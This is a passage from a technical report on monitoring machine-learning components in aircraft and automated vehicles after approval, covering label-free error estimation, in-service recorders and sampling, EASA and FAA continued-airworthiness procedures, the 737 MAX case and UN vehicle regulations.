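In fraud detection and credit scoring, ground truth arrives weeks to months after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. The tests above still work on late data, and Podkopaev and Ramdas designed theirs to accept it in batches, but detection takes longer. If ground truth for each landing comes three months late, the three-month detection time in the table becomes six months.

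Missing ground truth is harder to deal with. If the manufacturer checks a random tenth of landings, the test remains valid but takes ten times as long, about two and a half years to detect a doubling of the error rate. If it checks only the landings that pilots complained about, the error rate among them is a poor estimate of the fleet's.

Testing subgroups separately makes both problems worse. If the manufacturer tests 50 airports, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 5%. Dividing the 0.1% by 50 brings the total back down but raises the threshold to ln(50,000) = 10.8, so each airport needs about 28,000 cases instead of 18,000. Splitting the data adds much more delay than this correction does. If landings divide evenly, the fleet has to make 1.4 million of them, which takes 19 years at 200 a day. Testing only the fleet average would not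 solve this, because a doubling of the error rate at one airport would raise the average from 1 to just 1.02 errors in 1,000.

### Estimating errors without ground truth

Several methods estimate performance without waiting for true answers. The simplest uses the model's confidence. If a classifier gives its answers an average probability of 95%, the analyst expects 5% of them to be wrong. The main limitation, as *FMMO* (2026) notes, is that the estimate comes from confidence scores rather than true answers. At the converted taxiway, the detector's confidence would be as high as before, so the estimate would not reveal its errors.

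Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict where the monitored model makes large errors. They use labelled data to set a threshold on the predicted error, then track the share of new cases above it. Their false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that cases the second model flags but the monitored model handles well do not become more common in use. They do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

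Across the 7,273 simulated shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers also tested natural shifts by training income-prediction models on 2014 census data from single US states and applying them to other states and later years. Here the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but just 1.9% of its alarms were false. A likely reason for missed shifts is that the second model can only learn about weaknesses that appear in its own labelled data.

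*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that monitors disagreement between models. The method offers guarantees under certain assumptions, but its detection rates varied between runs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that estimating the loss of performance on new data is infeasible without some assumption, as is predicting the correct answers.

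A small amount of ground truth removes much of this dependence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take cheap substitute labels for many cases and true labels for a few. In its basic form, their estimate is

error rate = (substitute error rate on unlabelled cases) + (true error rate − substitute error rate on labelled cases).

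Suppose the substitute labels indicate errors in 0.5% of unlabelled landings. In the labelled landings they indicate 0.6%, but the true figure is 0.8%, so they are 0.2 percentage points too low. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.7%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the substitute labels are, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current use.

The reported gain from adding unlabelled images is modest. In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, each time step supplied one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images, and the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the 0.1% in the worked example.

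### Proxy measures for rare, severe failures

None of these methods can directly detect a rise in severe failures from 1 to 2 in a million within a useful time. Even the correction of Zhang and colleagues works only if the labelled cases include severe failures, and a random sample of a few thousand landings will almost certainly contain none. Manufacturers therefore need a proxy, a more frequent event whose rate rises and falls with that of severe failures. One candidate is a near miss, such as a landing that the pilot abandoned because the guidance was wrong. Another is a disagreement between sensors, such as the camera and satellite navigation placing the aircraft in different positions.

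Suppose the two sensors disagree on 1 landing in 1,000, and 1 disagreement in 1,000 comes with a severe error. Severe errors then occur once in a million landings. If disagreements and severe errors both become twice as frequent, a test on disagreements raises an alarm after about 18,000 landings, whereas a test on severe errors would take about 18 million.

Severe errors and disagreements between the sensors may not double together. An ageing satellite receiver would cause more disagreements even if the runway detector worked as well as before. Worse, severe errors could double with no increase in disagreements if both sensors are wrong in the same way. This could happen if the database of runway coordinates is out of date and the camera has locked on to a taxiway that the database still lists as a runway.

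The manufacturer can partly test whether a proxy tracks harm. It can compare airports and seasons to see whether those with more sensor disagreements also have more moderate errors, which are common enough to count. It can replay known failures, or simulate new ones, and check whether the proxy would have risen. It can also have people review a random sample of landings on which the sensors agreed, to look for errors the sensors shared.

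The link between moderate and severe errors remains the weak point, because confirming it directly takes as many severe failures as monitoring without the proxy would. The link can also change with the equipment, so the proxy needs to pass these checks again after a camera is replaced.

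## What do aircraft and vehicles record, and does it capture new conditions?

A manufacturer can have people check a random sample of landings only if the aircraft kept the images. Aircraft and cars already carry recorders, but engineers designed them for other purposes, mostly to explain crashes or check how people operate the machine.

| Recorder | Purpose | Contents | When it records |
|---|---|---|---|
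| Flight data recorder | Accident investigation | Readings such as altitude, speed, heading and control positions | Continuously, typically keeping the last 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Accident investigation | Speech and other sounds in the cockpit | Continuously, keeping the last two hours on many aircraft |
| Quick-access recorder | Routine monitoring by the airline | Much the same readings as the flight data recorder | On every flight, until staff download the data |
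| Event data recorder | Analysis of road crashes | Speed, braking, airbags and similar readings | For some seconds around a crash |
| Data storage system for automated driving | Showing whether the driver or the system was in control | A log of handovers and similar events | Each time a listed event occurs |

According to EASA's concept paper, large aeroplanes and large helicopters must carry two crash-protected recorders, but the data can be hard to read. Ireland's air accident investigators (AAIU, 2025) had difficulty with raw flight data during one investigation. EASA's guidance for new large helicopters now calls for documents that explain how to decode the data, but the agency did not think it proportionate to require a retrofit.

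Airlines learn from routine flights through flight data monitoring. Analysts search the recorded data for events such as approaches flown too fast, and for trends across many flights. The EU requires a monitoring programme for some categories of large aeroplane, and the programme does not need a crash-protected recorder. Flight data monitoring is the nearest existing equivalent to in-service monitoring of a learned component. However, Daedalean designed its runway detector for small private aircraft, which are not required to have a monitoring programme or a crash-protected recorder.

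### Recorders in road vehicles

A car's event data recorder constantly refreshes a temporary memory of recent readings and saves them when a crash occurs. Under UN Regulation No. 160 (EUR-Lex), the readings include anti-lock braking and the airbag warning lamp. If a failed sensor cannot supply a reading, the recorder notes the failure. Recording windows are short. For rollovers, a UN expert group agreed in February 2026 on an interval from 2.5 seconds before the event to 0.3 seconds after it, according to the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026). The UN rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) also aim to limit the recording of data unrelated to a crash, so a safe drive through unfamiliar snow would leave no record.

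The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods at up to 130 km/h. Cars with such a system need a data storage system that logs its interactions with the driver, such as when the driver switches it on or it prompts the driver to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible UN group said the main aim was to monitor safety performance and identify when the automated system was in control, with liability a secondary use. TRL, a British transport research organisation, says that logs of braking, signalling and fallback procedures help analysts reconstruct how a system behaved around an event.

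Such a log rarely records why a learned component made an error. Suppose a lane-keeping system mistakes a strip of fresh tar for a lane marking. The log may record when the driver took over, but not the tar. If the car drifted only slightly and the driver did nothing, there may be no entry.

Newer rules may partly close this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates considered a proposal in March 2026 to require images in the record under the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems. A vehicle would store images only when an event triggered the recording, from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the regulation, now No. 185, in June. GlobalAutoRegs lists further changes to the data recording specifications before adoption, so the final rule may differ from the March proposal.

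### What a useful record contains

If the runway detector wrongly draws a box around a taxiway on a wet morning, with low sun reflecting off the pavement, an analyst needs three things to find the cause: the image, the position of the box and the network's confidence in it. A compressed copy of the image is enough if it produces the same error when the network processes it again.

The model version matters because a fleet may run two versions during an update. UN Regulation No. 157 defines an identification number for the software relevant to approval. For a neural network, a checksum of the parameters would be a more precise identifier, because it changes whenever the parameters change.

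A record of each runtime monitor's state shows whether the system had any warning of the error. Without context such as the airport, time, weather, camera part number and exposure setting, analysts may be unable to tell whether an image belongs to the ODD. Dario and colleagues had this problem when their image records lacked weather data. The record should also show whether the pilot followed the guidance, corrected it or ignored it. A correction isn't ground truth, since a pilot may leave the path to avoid other traffic.

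Instead of the image, the system could save some of the numbers the network calculates internally. These take up far less space, and analysts can use them in two-sample tests. But nobody can mark the runway's position from them, so the numbers don't provide ground truth. If retraining changes how the network calculates them, numbers saved before and after can't be compared.

### EASA's recording provisions

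Objective EXP-04 in EASA's concept paper concerns confidence, not recording. It asks for a system that can indicate how confident it is in the learned component's output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. The objectives that follow build on it:

- EXP-05 to EXP-07 ask the system to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD, whether its outputs stay within performance limits, and whether its confidence stays at the specified level.
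- EXP-08 adds the results of these checks to the list of data to record.
- EXP-09 asks for a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour, and its interactions with the user, after the flight.

EASA distinguishes three uses for the recordings. Operators check that their crews use the system safely. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, looks for departures from expected behaviour, including drift in the inputs. Objectives SA-02 and SA-03 deal with the data and metrics for this monitoring. Accident investigators reconstruct what happened, which is the only use that requires crash-protected memory. One recording system may serve more than one use.

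The paper also describes ways to meet EXP-09. Recording should start automatically, either before the system starts or at the same time, and continue for as long as the system operates. For routine monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour. It should also let analysts reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. For accident investigation, EASA suggests that manufacturers may also need to record voices, or images of what users do at their workstations.

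As written, the recording provisions go well beyond the existing recorders, because the inputs to a runway detector are images. Their weakness is that they focus on deviations. A confident but wrong box on an image inside the ODD could pass all three checks, so the system would not flag a deviation. The image would still be available if the manufacturer saves images throughout the descent, but not if it saves them only when a check fails. The provisions do not mention random samples or the model version. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance.

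### How much storage do the images need?

Take a camera that produces 30 frames a second, each with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at three bytes per pixel. One uncompressed frame takes

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 6.2 million bytes, or 6.2 MB,

so the camera produces about 187 MB a second. The table compares four ways of recording a two-hour flight. It assumes that compressed video needs 8 megabits a second and that a record of the output, confidence and monitor states needs 200 bytes per frame.

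| What the aircraft keeps | Whole flight | Last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, uncompressed | 1.34 TB | 112 GB |
| 1% of frames, uncompressed | 13.4 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Continuous compressed video | 7.2 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Numbers only | 43 MB | 3.6 MB |

The runway detector matters mainly during the descent, so the last column is more relevant. At 1 GB or less per landing, storage is not a serious obstacle. Compressed video takes less space than the 1% sample, but compression discards fine detail, and the network might respond differently to the compressed copy. The manufacturer should test whether it does before relying on compressed video.

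A 1% sample can be taken in different ways. Saving one frame in a hundred from every landing gives 180 images per landing and includes every airport, although many of the images will look alike. Saving every frame from one landing in a hundred shows how an error developed, but a fleet with 200 landings a day would supply only two recorded landings a day. At that rate, detecting a rise from 1 error in 1,000 landings to 2 in 1,000 would take about 25 years. Saving a few random frames from every landing, plus short video clips around unusual events, would probably be better.

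### Which events should trigger a recording?

| Trigger | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | A cross-section of ordinary use | Most rare events, because the sample is small |
| Low confidence | Images on which the network's output is uncertain | Confident errors |
| Disagreement between sensors | Landings where the camera and satellite navigation give different positions | Errors that both sensors share |
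| Human takeover | Errors that the pilot or driver noticed | Errors that nobody noticed |

Saving data when there is low confidence, disagreement or takeover is an efficient way to find errors, but it gives a biased estimate of how common they are. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 landings and the detector makes an error on 200 of them, a rate of 0.2%. The recorder saves the 2,000 landings with the lowest confidence, and reviewers find 80 errors among them. Dividing by the saved landings gives an error rate of 4%, which is 20 times too high. Dividing by all landings gives 0.08%, less than half the true rate, because the recorder did not save the other 120 errors, which the detector made with high confidence.

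A random sample of the remaining landings corrects the estimate. If the recorder saves each landing i with a known probability πᵢ, then

estimated number of errors = sum of 1/πᵢ over the errors found.

The recorder saves every low-confidence landing, so the 80 errors among them count once each. If it also saves a random 1% of the other 98,000 landings, each error found there counts 100 times. On average the sample contains 1.2 errors, so the average estimate is 80 + 1.2 × 100 = 200. But a single sample can be far off. There is about a 30% chance that it contains no errors, which would leave the estimate at 80. With a 10% sample, the estimate would fall between about 167 and 233 roughly two times out of three.

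The formula fails if πᵢ is zero for some landings, so if a recorder saves only low-confidence cases, no later adjustment can recover the confident errors it missed. At the runway converted into a taxiway, for example, the number of recordings may stay the same even though every box is now wrong.

Adding triggers helps only to a limited extent. A recorder triggered by the three runtime monitors that Dario and colleagues combined would have saved about a third or more of the images and still missed about half of the errors.

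Human takeover may also disappear as a source of evidence. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

### Transfer, access and privacy

At 80 megabits a second, an aircraft would need about three hours to send 112 GB of uncompressed images, but only a minute to send 0.6 GB of compressed video. It could send the numerical record after every landing, and images only for triggered and randomly chosen cases. It could store the other images for a while, since compressed video of 100 landings would fill about 60 GB. If the manufacturer later learned that an airport had closed a runway, it could ask for images from earlier landings there.

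The manufacturer needs these recordings, but the airline or private owner usually holds them. EASA asks for timely and complete access for "those entitled to access and use" the data, but leaves open who is entitled. A sales contract could specify this. If sharing is voluntary, the owners who agree may fly in different conditions from those who refuse, in which case a random sample of their landings would not represent the fleet.

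For cars, UN Regulation No. 160 leaves the tools and methods for retrieving data to national or regional rules, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2021). The EU's additional rules, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to make the data available through a standard interface, protect it against manipulation and allow for anonymisation. For automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group planned guidance in 2026 on what "readily accessible" data means.

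If an airline used recordings of pilots' voices and actions to punish them, some pilots might hesitate to take over from the system. That would be dangerous, and it would make takeovers a less reliable measure of the system's errors. EU rules require flight data monitoring programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data.

Car cameras also record people who never agreed to it, such as pedestrians. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logs, covers privacy as well as events for post-market monitoring. Removing exact times and locations protects drivers, and the region, month and light level would still be enough for many comparisons. Blurring faces is more of a problem because it changes the input. A pedestrian detector might miss someone in the original image but find them in the blurred copy, or the reverse, so an analyst could not reliably reproduce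 the error.

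## How do continued-airworthiness rules apply to learned aircraft functions?

A learned runway detector would come under the same continued-airworthiness rules as a fuel pump. Continued airworthiness is the set of duties and procedures that keep an approved aircraft design safe through its operating life. It includes a procedure for acting on field data that long predates proposals to use neural networks in cockpits. In the EU, the duties come from Part 21, the rules for certifying aircraft and their parts, and fall first on the holder of the design approval, usually the manufacturer.

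### From a report to an airworthiness directive

EASA lists the steps in its concept paper, with the point of Part 21 behind each. The manufacturer takes the first three and EASA takes the rest:

1. The manufacturer collects, investigates and analyses data about the design in service (21.A.3A(a)).
2. It reports potential unsafe conditions to EASA (21.A.3A(b)).
3. It investigates those conditions (21.A.3A(c)).
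4. EASA decides whether a condition is unsafe (21.A.3B(b)).
5. EASA decides what action is needed (21.A.3B(d)3).
6. EASA sets the deadline for that action (21.A.3B(d)4).
7. EASA issues an airworthiness directive (21.A.3B(b)), after which nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying.

The manufacturer must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it. Broadly, a condition is unsafe if it could kill people or sharply reduce safety margins more often than the certification rules allow. EASA issues a directive if the condition comes from a deficiency in the aircraft and other aircraft are likely to have or develop it.

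The US procedure is similar. Section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations gives manufacturers 24 hours to report after they determine that one of 13 listed kinds of failure has occurred. The list includes engine failures, fires caused by equipment, and flight control faults that interfere with normal control. Under section 39.5, the FAA issues a directive, as EASA does, when a product is unsafe and others of the same design are likely to be unsafe too.

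The deadline depends on the risk. For a defect that would cause a catastrophe once in 10 million flight hours, EASA's guidance on Part 21 suggests an average of 1,500 flight hours to correct it, or about six months of airline flying. A defect ten times as dangerous gets 150 hours. The figures in the guidance follow one formula:

catastrophe rate per hour × hours allowed = 0.00015.

Each aircraft therefore has the same total risk of about 1 in 6,700 while it waits for the correction, whichever defect it has. Using the formula requires an estimate of the catastrophe rate.

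### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two accidents

The best-known failure of this procedure involved conventional software with hand-written rules. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

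The same aircraft had shown the same fault the day before. The crew on that flight stopped the nose-down movements by switching off the electric trim motor, and flew on to Jakarta. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, their log entry mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings but left out the stall warning, which had continued through the flight, and the use of the trim switches. The maintenance staff and the next crew therefore did not know how serious the fault was. The procedure can miss even a dramatic event at the first step if witnesses describe it incompletely.

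On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add a procedure to the flight manual. Pilots were to switch off the electric trim if the nose repeatedly moved down. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on a software change.

In December the FAA estimated what would happen without that change. Its analysis, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published a year later, predicted about 15 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet expected to reach some 4,800 aircraft. That was far too many to accept permanently, but it looked tolerable for a few months. Suppose each of the 4,800 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Then 15 accidents amount to

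15 / (4,800 × 30 × 3,000) = 3.5 in 100 million flight hours.

EASA's formula would allow about 4,300 hours, or 17 months, to correct such a defect. With some 300 aircraft in service, the chance of another accident in the next 132 days would have been about 1%.

The second accident came 132 days after the first, on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not move the trim by hand at the speed they were flying. EASA suspended flights on 12 March and the FAA did so on 13 March. The estimated probability of such an accident, 1%, was probably too low, although the accident could have been bad luck. The estimate depended on how often a sensor would fail and how often pilots would recover, and the new procedure was harder to carry out than the FAA had assumed.

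In this case the regulator had a wreck, a flight recorder and a known cause within weeks, yet it still underestimated the risk. A learned component whose error rate had gradually risen would give the regulator much less evidence.

### What EASA adds for learned components

EASA keeps the Part 21 procedure and adds two objectives for anyone seeking approval of a learned component. Under SA-02, the applicant should identify which data to record so that the safety assessment can continue in service. The data should help monitor in-service events, including trends that might erode the safety margin. They should also show whether the design assumptions still hold, especially those about the ODD; EASA gives distribution shift as an example of what to assess. This second purpose goes beyond usual defect reporting, because a fleet can start operating outside its ODD without any part failing.

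Under SA-03, the applicant should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before the component enters service. EASA gives no figures, so take the runway detector with invented ones:

- The metric is the share of landings on which the box misses the true runway by more than a set distance.
- The target is 1 landing in 1,000.
- The evaluation period is 18,000 landings, which is three months for a fleet that makes 200 a day.
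- The threshold is 30 errors in one period, against 18 expected at the target rate.

If the error rate hasn't changed and the manufacturer has ground truth for every landing, the count will still reach 30 by chance in about 0.6% of periods. If the error rate has doubled, the count will reach 30 in about 86% of periods, but if it has risen only to 1.5 errors in 1,000, the count will reach 30 in about 31%. Fixing the four values in advance also prevents a manufacturer from looking at a disappointing quarter and then deciding that 35 errors are acceptable.

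EU law already requires air traffic control providers that change their systems to specify, in the safety assessment, the monitoring criteria that will show whether the changed service still meets its safety criteria. SA-03 would bring a similar practice to aircraft.

### Borrowing from maintenance

For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting SA-03 through candidate certification maintenance requirements. A certification maintenance requirement is a periodic check that the safety analysis shows to be necessary, usually because a failure could otherwise stay hidden. Engineers propose candidates during certification, and those that pass review become mandatory for operators.

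Suppose a backup valve fails once in 100,000 hours and nobody notices, because the main valve is working. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken at any moment is at most about 1%. If the main valve fails once in 10 million hours, the chance of losing both is then at most

0.01 × 0.0000001 = 1 in a billion per flight hour,

which is the usual limit for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner. Without the check, the backup's failure probability would keep growing and the calculation would not hold.

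A rise in a learned component's error rate resembles the hidden valve failure, because nothing on the aircraft reveals it. A scheduled check would limit how long the rise could last. A mechanic can test a valve on one aircraft in an hour, but the check on the runway detector needs 18,000 landings from the whole fleet. An owner who makes 100 landings a year could not complete it alone, so the manufacturer would have to do the analysis and the owner would be required to hand over the data. EASA's text does not cover how a maintenance requirement would divide the work between them, and it leaves other fields, such as air traffic management, to separate guidance.

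### Updating the original safety assessment

EASA also expects manufacturers to repeat the original safety assessment with in-service data, to see whether the design still meets its safety objectives. Before approval, the applicant estimates the component's failure rate by taking its error rate on the development data and adding a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between its performance on that data and on unseen data. The applicant then accounts for errors that the software processing the network's output may catch.

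With invented figures, let the error rate be 0.10% of landings and the margin 0.05%, and let a later check catch 80% of errors. Wrong guidance should then reach the pilot on

(0.10% + 0.05%) × 0.2 = 0.03% of landings.

If the safety objective allows an undetected error rate of 0.04%, the design passes. If two years of field data show an error rate of 0.25%, and the software catches 80% of errors, the undetected rate becomes 0.05%. The design then no longer meets its objective, although no aircraft has crashed and no part has broken. The 80% figure also needs checking, because the software may catch fewer of the errors that arise in new conditions.

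EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating machine learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation. It also points out that machine learning error rates are averages, which can hide a much higher rate at one airport.

### Inputs outside the ODD and the limit on criticality

Field data and the original assessment can both be misleading if the component regularly receives inputs it was never approved for. EASA therefore expects the system to detect inputs outside the component's ODD and to have functions that maintain the intended behaviour when they occur. If conditions fall outside the wider operational domain of the whole system, the intended function is no longer possible. EASA then expects the system to remain safe and the crew to have alerts and procedures.

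Out-of-distribution inputs are fairly simple to detect when they are a few numbers, such as speed and height, because engineers can check each against its limits, but detection is much harder for images. EASA mentions out-of-distribution detectors as one technique, and a count of their alarms could also serve as an SA-03 metric. Security is another reason to monitor the fleet, because EASA warns that a learned component's protection against attack may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

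EASA has also limited the harm that an undetected decline in performance could do. Aviation engineers assign each piece of software or hardware an assurance level from A to E, based on the worst effect an error in it could have. At level A, an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and at level B, to a hazardous one, which is one step less severe. EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at levels A or B. It also will not let applicants lower the level of an item inside such a component, as they sometimes can in conventional designs by adding an independent backup. EASA cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives, and it will review the limit as experience grows.

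This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that early learned components will produce few serious events. A level C component that performs badly will mostly cause extra work for the crew, which they may not report. The first years of service could therefore look uneventful even if the monitoring doesn't work.

### Which texts bind an applicant?

Part 21 is binding law, but the provisions written for learned components have a weaker status.

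| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Special condition SC-AI-01 | April 2022 | Final; applied to individual certification projects |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |

A special condition is an extra requirement for a design with novel features that existing rules do not cover. EASA wrote one for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after an applicant proposed to include a neural network. It requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the main chapter of the concept paper, so guidance can become compulsory for a particular project. The condition refers to Issue 01 of the paper (December 2021) and does not by itself make the wording of Issue 02 compulsory. EASA can apply the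 Issue 02 wording through a certification review item, which records what the agency expects from one project.

EASA uses "should" throughout Issue 02, and an applicant could offer another way to show safety. But a company that wants its runway detector approved has good reason to follow Issue 02, because it is the only detailed account of what the agency expects.

EASA published draft rules for comment on 10 November 2025 as notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and accepted ways of meeting them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA explained that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. These duties resemble SA-02 and SA-03 and would cover all of aviation,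 including training and air traffic management. The proposal also rules out learning in operation for certified uses. Models would be retrained offline and updated through a controlled, documented change process.

The proposed specifications are general, so adopting them would not complete the framework. A second notice is meant to connect them with the existing rules for each field of aviation, as the EU AI Act requires. In September, EASA (2026) gave a conference of aviation authorities a list of its recent work, which included the first notice but not a second. No rule in force specifies how the new indicators would feed into the reports and directives of Part 21.

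Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA opened for comment until 12 August 2026, is further from being law. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where there may be no pilot present to report an error.

### The FAA's approach

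The FAA roadmap has no counterpart to SA-02 or SA-03. During the original approval, the manufacturer must consider the full range of conditions over the product's life. The existing programme for continued operational safety deals with later changes in the environment, as it does for conventional systems.

Inspectors and manufacturers already know the existing continued-airworthiness procedure, which is an advantage of applying it to learned functions. The FAA recognises that in-service data can reveal deficiencies quickly and show how urgently they need correcting. But its AI roadmap does not require manufacturers to set a threshold in advance, so a manufacturer could meet its terms without deciding how large a rise in errors should count as a deficiency. The agency also notes that having to assure each new version limits how often a manufacturer can update the model.

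The FAA is more cautious than EASA about criticality. It suggests starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects (level D) and moving to more critical ones with experience, while EASA's limit would allow level C. The FAA works through issue papers tailored to each project. In its July 2024 timetable, it expected the first papers setting out a stable policy for particular uses to appear in early 2026, but it gave no date for advisory circulars, which are its formal guidance, or for ARP6983/ED-324, the industry standard on learned components.

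### Is any learned function already in service?

In their public documents, the two agencies name no certified aircraft function that runs a neural network in service. EASA (2026) said that AI assistance to aircrew was being explored. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, treated the certification process itself as still under development. Neither agency was compiling a register, so an approval could exist that these documents don't mention, but a first certification would be an obvious example for them to give.

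The nearest case in the FAA's account is ACAS X, the newest standard for collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA says the system's risk models were developed through machine learning. The versions for airliners use tables of advice that engineers computed in advance by optimising over a statistical model of how aircraft encounter each other. The tables stay fixed in flight and reviewers can inspect every entry, so ACAS X is a poor guide to a network that interprets camera images. Both, however, depend on conditions staying similar to those they were developed for. If traffic patterns change, the statistical model behind the ACAS X tables may no longer fit.

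In Halldale, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, said that EASA did not expect to approve systems that do more than assist humans before 2035. Nobody therefore has a record of how well the Part 21 procedure works when a learned component's performance declines in service.

### Drift without a reportable event

The last five steps of the procedure begin only if somebody reports a potential unsafe condition in the second step, and drift may never give anyone a reason to. For example, the runway detector's average error rate rose from 0.195% to 0.67% because the fleet met more haze, but each wrong bounding box is the same kind of error that the regulator accepted at approval. The pilot looks out of the window, corrects the path and lands, so nothing on the FAA's list of 13 failures has occurred. A European manufacturer that looks only at individual reports would also find no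 condition to investigate.

The first step of the European procedure is broad enough to cover the change, because it requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data. SA-02 and SA-03 specify which data and what to compare it with. The duty still depends on the manufacturer getting the data, which is harder for small private aircraft because they are not required to have a monitoring programme.

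Crossing an SA-03 threshold also has no defined legal effect. EASA wants the data to allow the manufacturer to find the cause and "trigger corrective actions", but the two objectives do not make a crossed threshold a potential unsafe condition, which would start the 72-hour reporting deadline. The manufacturer could therefore investigate for a year before the deadline started. A rule that made every crossing reportable would prevent this delay but cause some false alarms. In the example above, one metric would produce a false alarm about once in 170 periods, or once in 40 years, but a manufacturer that tracked 50 metrics would have one nearly every year.

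A directive also requires a deficiency in the aircraft, and in a case of drift the aircraft is exactly as approved. Regulators can, however, treat a mismatch between an aircraft and its surroundings as unsafe. In December 2021 the FAA issued directives restricting certain landings wherever official notices warned that new 5G phone transmitters could interfere with radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The altimeters had not changed. But the FAA knew about the transmitters in advance, because phone companies had bought the frequencies at a public auction. Regulators would get no such notice of haze, and an airport that turns a runway into a taxiway has no reason to consider how the change affects a neural network.

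A similar restriction could be the quickest remedy for a learned component. Within days, a directive could forbid using the detector at certain airports or in haze while the manufacturer trains and tests a new version. Choosing the deadline for the fix would be harder, because EASA's formula needs the rate of catastrophes and field data gives only the rate of errors. Suppose the detector makes one extra error per 1,000 landings, and every error the pilots fail to correct causes a crash. If they fail to correct one error in 100,000, the extra risk is 1 in 100 million landings, and the formula, counted in landings instead of hours, allows 15,000 landings to fix the problem. If they fail to correct one in 1,000, it allows only 150 landings.

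The choice between those deadlines depends on how pilots respond when the guidance is wrong, and the estimate for the 737 MAX was probably wrong about this too. Pilots who come to rely on the detector may correct fewer errors each year, so the figure from certification can also become outdated. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems need periodic reassessment even when they have not changed. A reassessment could measure the pilots' response as well as the detector's errors, for example by giving crews wrong guidance in a simulator and counting how many notice.

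## How are automated vehicles monitored after approval?

Unlike an aircraft with a pilot, a driverless car has nobody on board to correct wrong guidance and report it afterwards, so authorities depend on the manufacturer's data, crash reports and complaints from other road users. In the EU and the UK, a public authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and monitoring duties come with the approval. US federal law requires no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards if it finds a defect.

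| Rules | Who reports | What, and how fast | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 (automated lane keeping) | Manufacturer | Critical incidents, with no deadline | Withdraw the approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | Manufacturer | Serious collisions without delay, some other problems within a month, totals every year | Withdraw the safety management certificate, which can end the approval |
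| US crash-reporting order and recall law | Manufacturers and operators | Serious crashes within five days, lesser ones monthly, safety defects within five working days | Investigate, fine, order a recall |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company responsible for how the vehicle drives, and licensed operators | Left to later regulations | Change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, or fine |

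### Lane keeping under UN Regulation No. 157

The UNECE, the UN body that hosts the international vehicle rules, calls its approach to lane keeping systems a "closed loop of field monitoring". The manufacturer must monitor crashes and other safety-relevant incidents caused by the engaged system, deal with safety gaps that appear on the road, and update the vehicles. It must also report critical incidents, such as a collision with another road user, to the approval authorities. These requirements set no metric or threshold. They also leave the manufacturer to judge first whether the system caused an incident, which is hard when the log does not include the camera images.

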